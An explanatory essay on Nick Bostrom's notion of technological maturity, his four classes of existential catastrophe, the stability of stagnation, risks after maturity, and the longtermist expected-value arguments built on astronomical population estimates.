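# Technological maturity in Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk

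## What Bostrom means by technological maturity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for the condition of a civilization whose economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. The term is part of his theory of existential risk, which concerns catastrophes that would end humanity's future or ruin it for good. His definition covers human extinction, but also catastrophes that people survive, provided they destroy humanity's "potential". Reaching technological maturity is a large part of what he means by this potential, and he sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity dies out before maturity, never reaches it, reaches it badly, or reaches it well and later loses its prospects.

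### Existential risk and "humanity"

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) redefined it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of that life or the permanent, drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". The event itself is an existential catastrophe. Adding "desirable" makes the concept depend partly on values, and adding "premature" ties it to technological maturity, because Bostrom counts an extinction as premature when it comes before maturity. If humanity realized a reasonably large part of its potential and then perished in the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, he would call that an existential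 success.

Bostrom uses "humanity" unusually broadly to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Descendants who had altered their biology so far that they could no longer interbreed with present people would still count as humanity, and so would minds that run on computers. He defines it this way because the boundary of a biological species need not match what people have reason to value. Some transformations of *Homo sapiens* might be very good, and permanently preventing all of them might itself be an existential catastrophe. The broad definition is particularly relevant to maturity because a civilization near the limits of technology could redesign its own members. Under a narrower definition, humanity might then disappear even if the civilization succeeded.

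### The definition of 2013

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom calls a civilization technologically mature once its capabilities bring both its control over nature and its economic productivity "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved".

Productivity is how much a civilization can make from the resources it has. Bostrom relies on the economist's distinction between a production function, which describes the output that given inputs yield, and the stock of inputs. He thinks a civilization would probably reach maturity while it still held only one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would then need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources it could eventually reach. Its know-how would therefore peak near the start of its history, long before its wealth did. "Control over nature" must likewise mean control relative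 to the resources at hand, or a young civilization on a single planet could never qualify as mature.

Bostrom uses "feasibly" to mean what a civilization could achieve "in the fullness of time" and without "catastrophic defeaters", disasters that would stop its development. Suppose a nuclear war left the survivors farming with hand tools forever. They would fall far short of Bostrom's maximum, which is the level that development could have reached without the war. If the maximum were instead the best that the survivors could manage, their ruined world would count as mature. A civilization can be mature without making every possible improvement, but Bostrom puts no figure on "close to", so no sharp line separates the mature from the nearly mature.

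Bostrom defines technological maturity by a level of capability rather than a list of inventions. Nobody could write a complete list today, since some of the relevant capabilities may be beyond what anyone can yet imagine. As examples, Bostrom suggests that a mature civilization could presumably colonize space on a large scale with von Neumann probes, which are automated spacecraft that build copies of themselves. It could modify and enhance human biology, perhaps through molecular nanotechnology, which is machinery that works at the scale of single molecules. It could also build extremely powerful computers and use them to run whole-brain emulations (software reproductions of human brains) and entirely artificial minds that are sentient and superintelligent. If one of these turned out to be physically impossible, the feasible maximum would be lower than Bostrom supposes, but the definition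 would still hold.

### Capabilities that nobody uses

In a note to the definition (note 14), Bostrom adds that a mature civilization need not have deployed any particular technology, as long as it could develop and deploy it "easily and quickly" if it decided to. His example is a civilization of superintelligent machines, which would already be mature even if it had built very little, because it could rapidly invent and build whatever was missing.

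A civilization that could build the technologies but chooses not to is also mature. A related case from Bostrom supports this reading. He imagines a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities it doesn't use, and he classes this as a flawed form of maturity.

A civilization whose rulers permanently block research is harder to classify. Bostrom gives a stable global regime of this kind as an example of permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make the regime impossible to overthrow. His classification fits a regime that froze technology early, because the missing technologies might take centuries to develop even if the rulers changed their minds. It is less clear whether a civilization is mature if its rulers own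 a superintelligent machine that could supply those technologies within a year, but forbid anyone to use it. The technologies are available if the rulers' decision counts as the civilization's, but not if the population's does. Bostrom does not settle this in his note, though he described a similar case in 2002. He remarked that a badly programmed superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely would have to be rather limited, because otherwise it would itself be a form of the advanced civilization it was preventing.

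### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which addresses whether a civilization that keeps doing research will mature. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, for all useful information that people pass on through culture, so the term covers language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors.

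His main reason is that short-term neglect does not matter in the long run. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, researchers may reach it by an indirect one, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where the sand is poured determines where piles build up first, but with enough sand the whole box fills.

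Bostrom also argues against the idea that progress will level off not far above the present. If a hard technology can be broken down into many feasible steps, its difficulty only delays it. A permanent barrier would require something else, such as enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers can neither build by trial and error nor test in parts. He cites Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, on how added safety mechanisms create new ways for things to go wrong, and Jaron Lanier's suggestion that software development has run into a complexity barrier. But he argues that for progress to level off, barriers would have to block every route to a radically changed human condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

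That reply works well for a goal that can be reached in many ways, such as a much longer life. It supports the conjecture less well, because the conjecture covers *all* important basic capabilities, including any that only one technology can provide. A single barrier to such a technology would make the conjecture false. The sand analogy does not help here, because it assumes a box with no sealed compartments.

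Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of work would produce it, or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. In the first case, the technology isn't feasible, so the maximum is lower and humanity can still reach maturity. In the second, the maximum stays the same, and if enough such technologies were never developed, humanity could do research forever without reaching maturity.

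### The charge of determinism

The conjecture concerns what happens if research continues, so someone who accepts it may still expect research to stop. This largely distinguishes it from technological determinism, a view it can resemble, which holds that technology follows its own course and carries society along with it, leaving little to human choice. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that progress may be less inevitable than it appears, since many regions have had great difficulty building institutions that support growth, and progress has often stalled or reversed for long periods.

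The 2009 paper also leaves much room for contingency. Bostrom allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or a slow trickle of invention might replace it. Having a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. The results depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and culture, people's choices, and chance.

The conjecture still implies a narrower determinism. If it is true and research continues, people can choose when a capability arrives and what to do with it, but they cannot avoid it forever. A society that permanently banned one dangerous technology while continuing the rest of its science would be a counterexample. Bostrom's discussion of giving up technological development as a whole suggests why he might doubt that such a ban would last: every country and every underground movement would have to comply, for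 tens of thousands of years and beyond. He also says that one can find the underlying idea plausible without believing the conjecture strictly true, and then look for exceptions, of which lasting bans on single technologies seem the natural candidates.

### Whether there is a single maximum

The definition assumes a maximum that a civilization can come close to. This maximum cannot be control over everything, because the supply of free energy limits what any civilization can produce and some goods are scarce by their nature. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post on Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of coming first in a contest, which not everyone can do however advanced their technology.

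Physics offers a more exact way to measure part of technological maturity. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, ranks civilizations by the number of control operations they can perform per second. A control operation sets one two-valued feature of matter, such as a bit in a computer, to a specified value. The number is Ω = P/ε, where P is the civilization's power and ε is the energy each operation uses. On a logarithmic scale this becomes K + B, where K measures power, B measures efficiency, and one unit of either is a factor of ten billion. Humanity has K = 0.73. Its computer logic has B = −0.78, so an operation uses roughly sixty million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. By this one measure, present technology is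 far from mature.

The scale brings out two complications in Bostrom's definition, though it was not designed to test it. A small civilization with superb devices and a vast one with crude devices can have the same total, so the total alone does not show how mature a civilization is in Bostrom's sense, which is mainly about efficiency. Operations of different classes, such as building things and storing information, are also not interchangeable, so Gurses takes the largest capacity in any class as the overall figure. Without a convention like this, there is a frontier of possible combinations and no single highest point. This is only a minor problem for Bostrom's definition, because a civilization can still be close to a frontier. The limits also depend on physics as known in 2026. A discovery could move them without changing how well existing devices work, so a civilization might wrongly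 believe itself mature.

A more serious problem is that the maximum may depend on the path of development. Bostrom grants in the 2009 paper that one might believe in bifurcation points, where history could take either of two paths and end with quite different technological systems. If each path closed off the other, there would be several maxima, and a civilization could be near one and far from the rest. If the completion conjecture is true, this problem doesn't arise for important basic capabilities, because every path on which research continues leads to them.

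Possible exceptions are the "prudential barriers" described in a Goodreads reader's notes on *Deep Utopia*. These arise when a technology would be good to have but the step towards it looks too dangerous to take. The example is an experiment that is in fact safe, but only running it could reveal the physics that makes it so. Beforehand, it seems to carry an unacceptable risk of vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. A careful civilization would never run the experiment, so it would remain below a level it could have reached. The word "feasibly" leaves unclear which of the two levels is the maximum.

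### Superintelligence, posthumanity and the good society

Superintelligence is a property of minds, unlike maturity, which is a property of a civilization. In the 2009 paper, a superintelligence is far more effective than a human brain in practically all intellectual work, including science and strategy. Bostrom expects a mature civilization to be superintelligent or to have superintelligent advisers. But a superintelligence makes its civilization mature only if it can invent and implement the missing technologies rapidly. One that needed centuries of experiments, or that could not act on its designs, would not be enough.

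The "posthuman condition" is the older idea. In 2002 Bostrom used "posthumanity", a society of technologically highly enhanced beings, where the 2013 classification uses maturity. Bostrom loosened the term in 2009, so that it no longer required changes to human nature. A condition is posthuman in that paper if it has at least one of these features:

- a population above one trillion;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
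- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed today's human maximum by over two standard deviations;
- almost total control by most people, most of the time, of what their senses take in;
- psychological suffering that has become rare;
- any other change of comparable magnitude.

Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary. Most of it describes how people actually live, while maturity concerns what a civilization could do. A mature society that left its powers unused might have a small population with short lives and plenty of suffering. A society whose members lived for 600 years would be posthuman even if its technology stalled far from the feasible maximum, so the change to maturity also required more advanced technology.

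A mature society need not be a good one either. Bostrom avoids the word "progress" in 2009 because growing capability does not by definition make things better. In 2013 he says humanity should aim for a state that combines technology with greater intelligence and sounder judgment, a better ability to coordinate globally, and values that have not been corrupted along the way. In describing *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life after such a success, he likewise distinguishes having near-magical powers from governing them well and using them for good. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, says the utopia presupposes that humanity has met moral and political challenges as well as technological ones.

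### The wording of 2024

*Deep Utopia* also has a new definition of maturity. According to a reader's quotation on Goodreads, maturity is a condition in which capabilities exist that provide a level of control over nature "close to the maximum that could be achieved in the fullness of time". The newsletter *New Book Summary* paraphrases it similarly. The new definition omits economic productivity, the word "feasibly" and the proviso about catastrophic defeaters.

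The omission of productivity may matter less than it seems. Clegg (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, quotes Bostrom as saying that the purpose of technology is "to allow us to accomplish more with less effort", which is close to what an economist means by productivity. Complete control over matter would also bring most of the power to produce things. In the world of the book, human labor is obsolete, so the usual measure of productivity, output per hour of human work, would mean little.

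The two wordings can still classify a civilization differently because of its social organization. In 2009 Bostrom used "technology" broadly, to include institutions and even rules for running meetings, which raise productivity without increasing control over nature. A civilization with perfect machines but no idea how to organize their use could therefore meet the 2024 definition but be too unproductive to meet the 2013 one. The 2013 wording is the relevant one for classifying existential catastrophes, since Bostrom framed his four classes in its terms.

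## The four kinds of existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 classification divides existential catastrophes into four kinds, according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity and in what condition. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity, but its situation is bad from the outset. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in a good situation that is later ruined.

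### Falling short of maturity

Human extinction here means premature extinction, such as from an engineered virus that killed everyone this century. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so, so another intelligent species might evolve to take humanity's place. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and even less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes. A successor might also lack the qualities that people have reason to value. He counts the extinction as a catastrophe whatever evolves afterwards. This fits a little awkwardly with his definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which a new intelligent species would seem to satisfy.

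In an *unrecovered collapse*, one of the three subclasses of permanent stagnation, humanity loses much of its present capability and never regains it. A global nuclear war might start one, but Bostrom thinks survivors might well rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why they would not. Possible reasons are that the disaster destroyed a resource needed for recovery, that the human gene pool degenerated irreversibly, or that someone discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization and the discovery could not be undone.

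In *plateauing*, progress levels off far below maturity, as it would under a stable world regime that blocked new technology. This need not look like a disaster at the time. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* includes the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the long-term loss may already be certain.

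*Recurrent collapse* is a long series of falls and recoveries. For example, every industrial civilization might sooner or later fight a nuclear war that a few people survive. The cause has to be strong enough to destroy civilization everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. It also has to strike every time, even though circumstances vary and later civilizations try to learn from earlier ones. Bostrom supposes that the series goes on for a very long time and ends when humanity dies out without having reached technological maturity.

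### Reaching maturity and failing

Bostrom describes a flawed realization as "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that it allows only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct it later. In an *unconsummated realization*, humanity has mature technology but fails to put it to good use. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines without conscious experience have replaced biological people. Such a world might be immensely wealthy and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to benefit. In less extreme versions, minds exist but are far less happy than they could have been, or they are happy but their world lacks some other essential good.

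In an *ephemeral realization*, humanity uses mature technology well at first, but has reached technological maturity in a way that makes decay inevitable. For example, it might reach maturity with internal divisions that are bound to split it into competing factions. By then, it might have missed its last good chance to form a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. Without coordination, the factions might fight wars or burn up cosmic resources in a race to colonize space.

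Subsequent ruination also begins well, but the starting conditions don't make the bad ending inevitable. For example, hostile aliens could destroy a flourishing, mature humanity. Bostrom includes this class for completeness. He thinks people today can do nothing about it except help humanity to mature in good condition, though the probability of such ruin affects how much they gain by preventing the other three kinds.

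### The schemes of 2002 and 2009

In 2002 Bostrom used four other classes, partly named after T. S. Eliot's lines on how the world ends, with "posthumanity" as the reference point. *Bangs* are relatively sudden extinctions. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, perhaps because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that a primitive society would need to industrialize. In a *shriek*, humanity attains some form of posthumanity, but only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". One human mind running on a computer might, for example, enhance itself until it could impose its selfish preferences on everyone else. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization gradually loses what people value. Competition could cause this if those who spent resources on play kept losing ground to those who spent everything on expansion.

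The 2009 paper sorts possible futures, rather than catastrophes, into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, which can be good or bad. Bostrom gives unrecovered collapse no separate family because he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from.

| Class in 2013 | Closest class in 2002 | Closest scenario in 2009 |
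|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bangs | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Crunches | Recurrent collapse; plateau |
| Flawed realization | Shrieks; whimpers that the starting conditions make inevitable | Posthumanity |
| Subsequent ruination | Whimpers with a later cause, such as hostile aliens | Posthumanity |

Replacing posthumanity with technological maturity as the standard removed a difficulty about plateaus. Bostrom noted in 2009 that if a regime used mind control or surveillance to stop technology permanently, those tools might change human life so much that the result would count as posthuman rather than as a plateau. Under the maturity standard, a regime that has mind control and little else is still far from the feasible maximum, so it counts as stagnation.

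The new scheme also depends less on speed. Under the 2002 scheme, if humanity dwindled away over a thousand years, that would strictly be neither a bang, which is sudden, nor a crunch, in which people live on. Bostrom then classed destruction by aliens as a whimper partly because a civilization spread across galaxies would take a long time to conquer. In the 2013 scheme, the classification depends on whether the disaster comes before or after technological maturity, and whether it was already inevitable when humanity matured.

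### Descriptive and evaluative classes

Bostrom points out that an observer could identify human extinction and permanent stagnation without any view about what is good. Identifying flawed realization and subsequent ruination requires a value judgment, because both depend on how much value a future contains compared with what it could have contained. He compares existential risk to democracy. Anyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but classifying some other cases requires taking a stand on a normative question.

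Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe can depend heavily on the values used to judge it. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a large part of what is desirable is that people alive in 2002 should live to see posthumanity, then even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a shriek, because most of them would be dead. In 2013 he assumed, for simplicity, that the value of a life doesn't depend on when it occurs, and he called a delay of several million years "brief". People may also be wrong about their values. Bostrom observes that even if a reliable genie offered humanity any future it liked, humanity could choose one that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed.

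An existential catastrophe is therefore not bad by definition. Premature extinction counts as one even if some theory of value makes it relatively benign, and Bostrom notes that one catastrophe could be beneficial by preventing a worse one that was otherwise certain. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom's definition of bangs included the implicit assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer had been right that it is better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide would be an existential disaster under the new definition but not under the old one.

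Permanent stagnation fits the general definition less neatly. That definition concerns lost potential for *desirable* development, but the class covers every case in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. If maturity offered nothing desirable, a stagnant humanity would belong to the class without meeting the definition. Bostrom links the class to the definition by arguing that losing the chance of maturity is, on the face of it, an enormous loss, since mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

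### Borderline cases

Dying out after a long and successful period of technological maturity is not an existential catastrophe. If humanity died out only a century after reaching maturity, the event would not belong to the class of human extinction, which covers only extinction before technological maturity, but it would normally count as flawed realization or subsequent ruination. Bostrom suggests that the best plan for a mature civilization could be to save free energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations need less of it. A civilization that saved energy for ten billion years and then died out might therefore have realized very little of its potential, despite its long maturity.

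If civilization collapses, takes 10,000 years to recover, and then reaches technological maturity in good condition, the collapse was not an existential catastrophe, however many people died. Bostrom called such a disaster "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", though he added that perhaps people should view both this kind of disaster and existential catastrophes as unimaginably bad.

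Survivors could not know which kind of collapse they were in. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) examines what recovery would involve, beginning with agriculture. Survivors might have productive crop varieties and books on farming, but also damaged soil and little accessible phosphorus, a crucial fertilizer. They may also need a suitable climate. Agriculture arose in the present warm period between ice ages but not in two earlier ones, although people then seem to have had similar mental abilities. Baum and colleagues offer a rough starting estimate that one warm period in three is suitable, but warn that the data are too sparse for reliable conclusions. Such periods come about every 100,000 years, so survivors who missed this one might have to wait several hundred thousand years. That delay would still be brief by Bostrom's standard, but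 a small, isolated population probably would not survive that long.

A mature civilization that makes little use of its powers is harder to classify. Bostrom describes unconsummated realization as a failure to put mature technology to good use, which suggests that neglect is enough. But a flawed realization must also be irremediable, and a civilization that could start using its powers tomorrow could still fix this. Convergence Analysis distinguishes destroying humanity's potential from keeping it but never using it well, and counts only the first as an existential catastrophe. On that view, a civilization that remained free to use its powers could waste its whole future without suffering an existential catastrophe. Bostrom may disagree, since he says that a miserable population with great unused capabilities would be a catastrophe "if not reversed". That condition depends on what people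 actually do later as well as on what they could do.

### Why stagnation is unstable

Bostrom argues that stagnation is unlikely to last over very long periods. To remain stagnant, humanity would have to stay above the minimum level of technology needed for survival and below technological maturity. The longer the period, the more likely humanity is to leave this range, either by reaching maturity or by going extinct.

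For recurrent collapse, let *pₙ* be the chance that the pattern ends in round *n*, given that it has lasted until then. The probability that it lasts *N* rounds is (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *p_N*). With a constant chance of 1%, the probability of lasting 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Bostrom stated in 2009 that the pattern ends with probability one unless the chance of its ending in each round falls to zero fast enough. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall too slowly, so the pattern is still certain to end, but with chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has an even chance of lasting forever.

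There is no obvious reason why a series of collapses should become so much more stable with each round. But a plateau might become more stable if a regime kept improving its surveillance and grew steadily harder to overthrow, so Bostrom considers plateaus somewhat more likely to last. A regime confined to Earth would still face a warming Sun, which Baum and colleagues expect to make the planet uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. They think a civilization like today's would probably die out or transform itself much sooner.

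It remains unclear whether stagnation is more likely to end in maturity or in extinction. The line between permanent stagnation and human extinction is also blurred, because a humanity that stagnates until the Sun kills it has died out before maturity. One can still separate the two classes by asking whether the extinction itself destroyed humanity's potential or the potential was already lost.

### Risk after maturity

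If humanity reaches technological maturity in good condition, Bostrom expects the risk of later ruin to be low, perhaps extremely low. But as with stagnation, any constant risk would eventually end a mature civilization. At a risk of one in a thousand per century, the average time until ruin is 100,000 years. For humanity to have a good chance of surviving indefinitely, the risk would have to keep falling.

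One of his three reasons is that humanity would have many self-sustaining space colonies, so a disaster confined to one planet could not kill everyone. Colonies would protect humanity from extinction by asteroids or supervolcanoes, but some threats can spread through space. In his blog post *The end of the worlds*, Anders Sandberg notes that a black hole could absorb a planet or star without consuming its neighbors, whereas vacuum decay would spread without limit at the speed of light. Self-replicating machines released by accident probably could not cross space, but someone could design machines that can.

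JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that expansion could make catastrophe more likely, since someone in any independent settlement might start a disaster that destroys them all. Suppose a million settlements each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so. The combined risk is about one in a thousand per year, and the chance of survival falls below one half after roughly 700 years. But the threats are speculative. JordanStone guesses that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. One commenter replies that civilizations could defend themselves against most of these threats, or that the threats rest on doubtful physics.

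Another reply, in a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, is that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could put some of humanity permanently out of danger. Speed alone would not save them from vacuum decay, which would eventually overtake anything slower than light if space were not expanding. The comment's stronger point is that the accelerating expansion of the universe will divide it into regions that cannot affect one another, though this will take 100 to 150 billion years for the galaxies nearest to ours. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, defends settlement more modestly, arguing that some colonies might deliberately isolate themselves. That would help against a plague or a hostile AI that spread through communications, and a few surviving colonies could be enough for a long future.

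Bostrom's second reason is that a mature civilization would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. Surviving a discovery is also some evidence that it isn't fatal. But the civilization could still possess the dangerous technologies it had already discovered. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an easily made technology that causes enormous harm, allows no effective defense, and can't be uninvented once drawn. The reason is also weaker for a civilization that counts as mature because its superintelligent machines *could* quickly invent whatever is missing, since it may still have most of its dangerous inventions to make when it matures.

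Bostrom's third reason is that a mature civilization would have superintelligent foresight and the technology to act on it. He concedes that foresight is useless when no effective action is available. JordanStone suspects that attack will beat defense at the limits of technology, in which case safety would depend on stopping every attacker in advance. Foresight also doesn't guarantee peace among several mature powers, since each might see that an arms race was wasteful and still arm itself out of fear of the others.

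Bostrom replies that if maturity without a singleton leads inevitably to degeneration, then a civilization that has avoided flawed realization must be able to solve its coordination problems. This follows from his definitions, but it only reclassifies the danger from subsequent ruination to flawed realization, without making conflict less likely. A singleton also has its own dangers, and he warns that control strong enough to monitor everyone could produce a permanent totalitarian regime.

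Bostrom thinks the main remaining source of risk may be hostile outsiders, either extraterrestrials or the operators of a computer simulation, if humanity lives in one. In 2002 he imagined aliens who for some unknown reason had much better technology. Humanity would have less to fear from such a gap if its own technology were close to the feasible maximum, but aliens who had matured a billion years earlier could still command far more matter and energy. The operators of a simulation could switch off every colony at once, so neither colonies nor foresight would offer much protection against them.

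## Why reaching maturity carries weight in longtermist arguments

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be among people's main moral concerns. Longtermists care about technological maturity mainly because of what could follow it. Bostrom's reasoning amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technologically mature civilization could create vastly more value than humanity could without maturity.
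2. If humanity reaches maturity in good condition, existential risk will then stay low for long enough to realize much of that value.
3. Futures in which humanity survives are mostly either near-best or near-worthless.

The longtermist conclusion is that people who want to do as much good as possible, whoever benefits, should focus on making it more likely that humanity reaches technological maturity in good condition.

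The argument depends on ranking actions by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It also depends on judging outcomes by their total value, a standard that some philosophers reject. If the first two premises are true, preventing existential catastrophe is enormously valuable, but without the third, something else might be even more valuable.

### What a mature civilization could create

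Bostrom starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also eliminate the rest of history.

Bostrom's lowest estimate of how much human life the future might contain assumes that humanity stays on Earth. A population of a billion lasting a billion years would live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. With space colonization, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life. He assumes that humanity can reach galaxies that are now up to about 15 billion light-years away, and that for every thousand stars there is one planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. He admits that some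 of these numbers are debatable, but the total would still be astronomical if they were wrong by a few orders of magnitude.

Counting minds that run on computers raises the estimate to 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom assumes that a star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once for five billion years, which he takes as a star's average life. The 10⁴² figure comes from the futurist Robert Bradbury and assumes efficient computers built with advanced nanotechnology.

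Maturity carries much weight only if the larger estimates of future lives are used. Earth could support 10¹⁶ lives with technology not far beyond today's, if people could sustain it. A future with 10⁵² lives would require technology much closer to the feasible maximum, both to reach the stars and to use their energy efficiently. If humanity stagnated comfortably on Earth for a billion years, it would produce only one in 10³⁶ of the lives that were possible. This is why Bostrom can treat permanent stagnation as a loss comparable to extinction.

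Bostrom's argument doesn't require confidence in the figure of 10⁵². If the figure has a 1% chance of being correct, and the future is otherwise assumed to have no value, the expected number of future lives is 10⁵⁰. Lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is therefore worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. In the version of the paper on his website, Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. This understates what follows from his own assumptions by a factor of ten billion, though either number is far larger than the roughly eight billion people alive today.

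The same calculation would work with almost any credence in the estimate. If the chance that it is correct were one in 10³⁰ instead of 1%, the tiny reduction in risk would still be worth a hundred lives. This reasoning lets very remote possibilities outweigh guaranteed benefits, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that theories that add up value have unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities. The estimates are good evidence that a mature civilization could be very large, but they are an unreliable basis for calculating expected value.

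These estimates also describe how many people the available resources could support, which may be very different from how many will live. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that fertility has been below replacement for decades in most developed countries, although present technology could support far more people. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people ever live. Nobody can forecast fertility thousands of years ahead with much confidence, but the expected value of a mature civilization depends on what it probably would do, while the premise concerns only what it *could* do. Thorstad suggests that digital populations programmed to value expansion would be much more likely than humans to approach the maximum.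 The largest estimates therefore depend on such digital populations, and on the assumption that their lives have the same value as human lives.

### Safety before speed

If a mature civilization could be so valuable, each year's delay in reaching it loses a great deal. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, accepts that the loss is extremely large, but concludes that utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its pace. For example, if humanity could use the resources of space for a billion years and would create the same value in each, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total on average, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose.

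Even under this comparison, a delay helps only if it lowers the total risk, because a slower route to maturity also leaves humanity exposed for longer to the risks it already faces. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) often favors only short delays. This doesn't change his ranking, because he considers only the interests of existing people in that paper and leaves the impersonal question for later work.

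Bostrom turns the priority of safety into a rule of thumb for impartial altruism, which he calls maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Since nobody can rule out imminent extinction, the worst case is much the same whatever people do, and following maximin would mean living for immediate enjoyment.

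Under maxipok, humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than try to stay where it is, even if this makes its condition less sustainable for a while. Bostrom compares the present human condition to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time, and it can travel through space for a very long time, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. If its controllers reduced the thrust until it only hovered, it would stay in one place for longer and then crash. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

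The rocket analogy counts against stopping halfway to maturity but not in favor of getting there faster, even though the rocket has to burn fuel faster to escape. Bostrom says that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best, because a civilization might doom itself by acquiring some technologies before it has enough insight and coordination. He also notes that the problem of minimizing existential risk has no known solution, unlike the problem of how fast to burn fuel. The analogy also assumes that humanity has somewhere safe to go.

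### Whether the danger passes

Bostrom expects a mature humanity to be safer because it would have space colonies, fewer dangerous discoveries ahead of it, and superintelligent foresight. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows how much depends on such a fall in risk. His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

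*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At an existential risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as a single century. Removing all of this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged would raise that to five times, a gain of one century's value.

Removing a given share of the current existential risk is worth the same at any constant level of risk. When the risk is higher, people have more danger to remove, but the future they save is shorter, and these effects cancel out. Convincing people that existential risk is high therefore doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it, unless the risk will fall later. If people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points, a high risk weakens the case. The same cut is worth a hundred times more when the constant risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

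The result is very different if humanity is in a time of perils, meaning that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future, including this century, is worth 10,000 centuries. An 80% chance of survival reduces that to 8,000, so removing this century's risk adds 2,000 centuries' worth of value instead of one.

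The dangerous period also has to be short. The following table, based on Thorstad's figures, shows the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of present value.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
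| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

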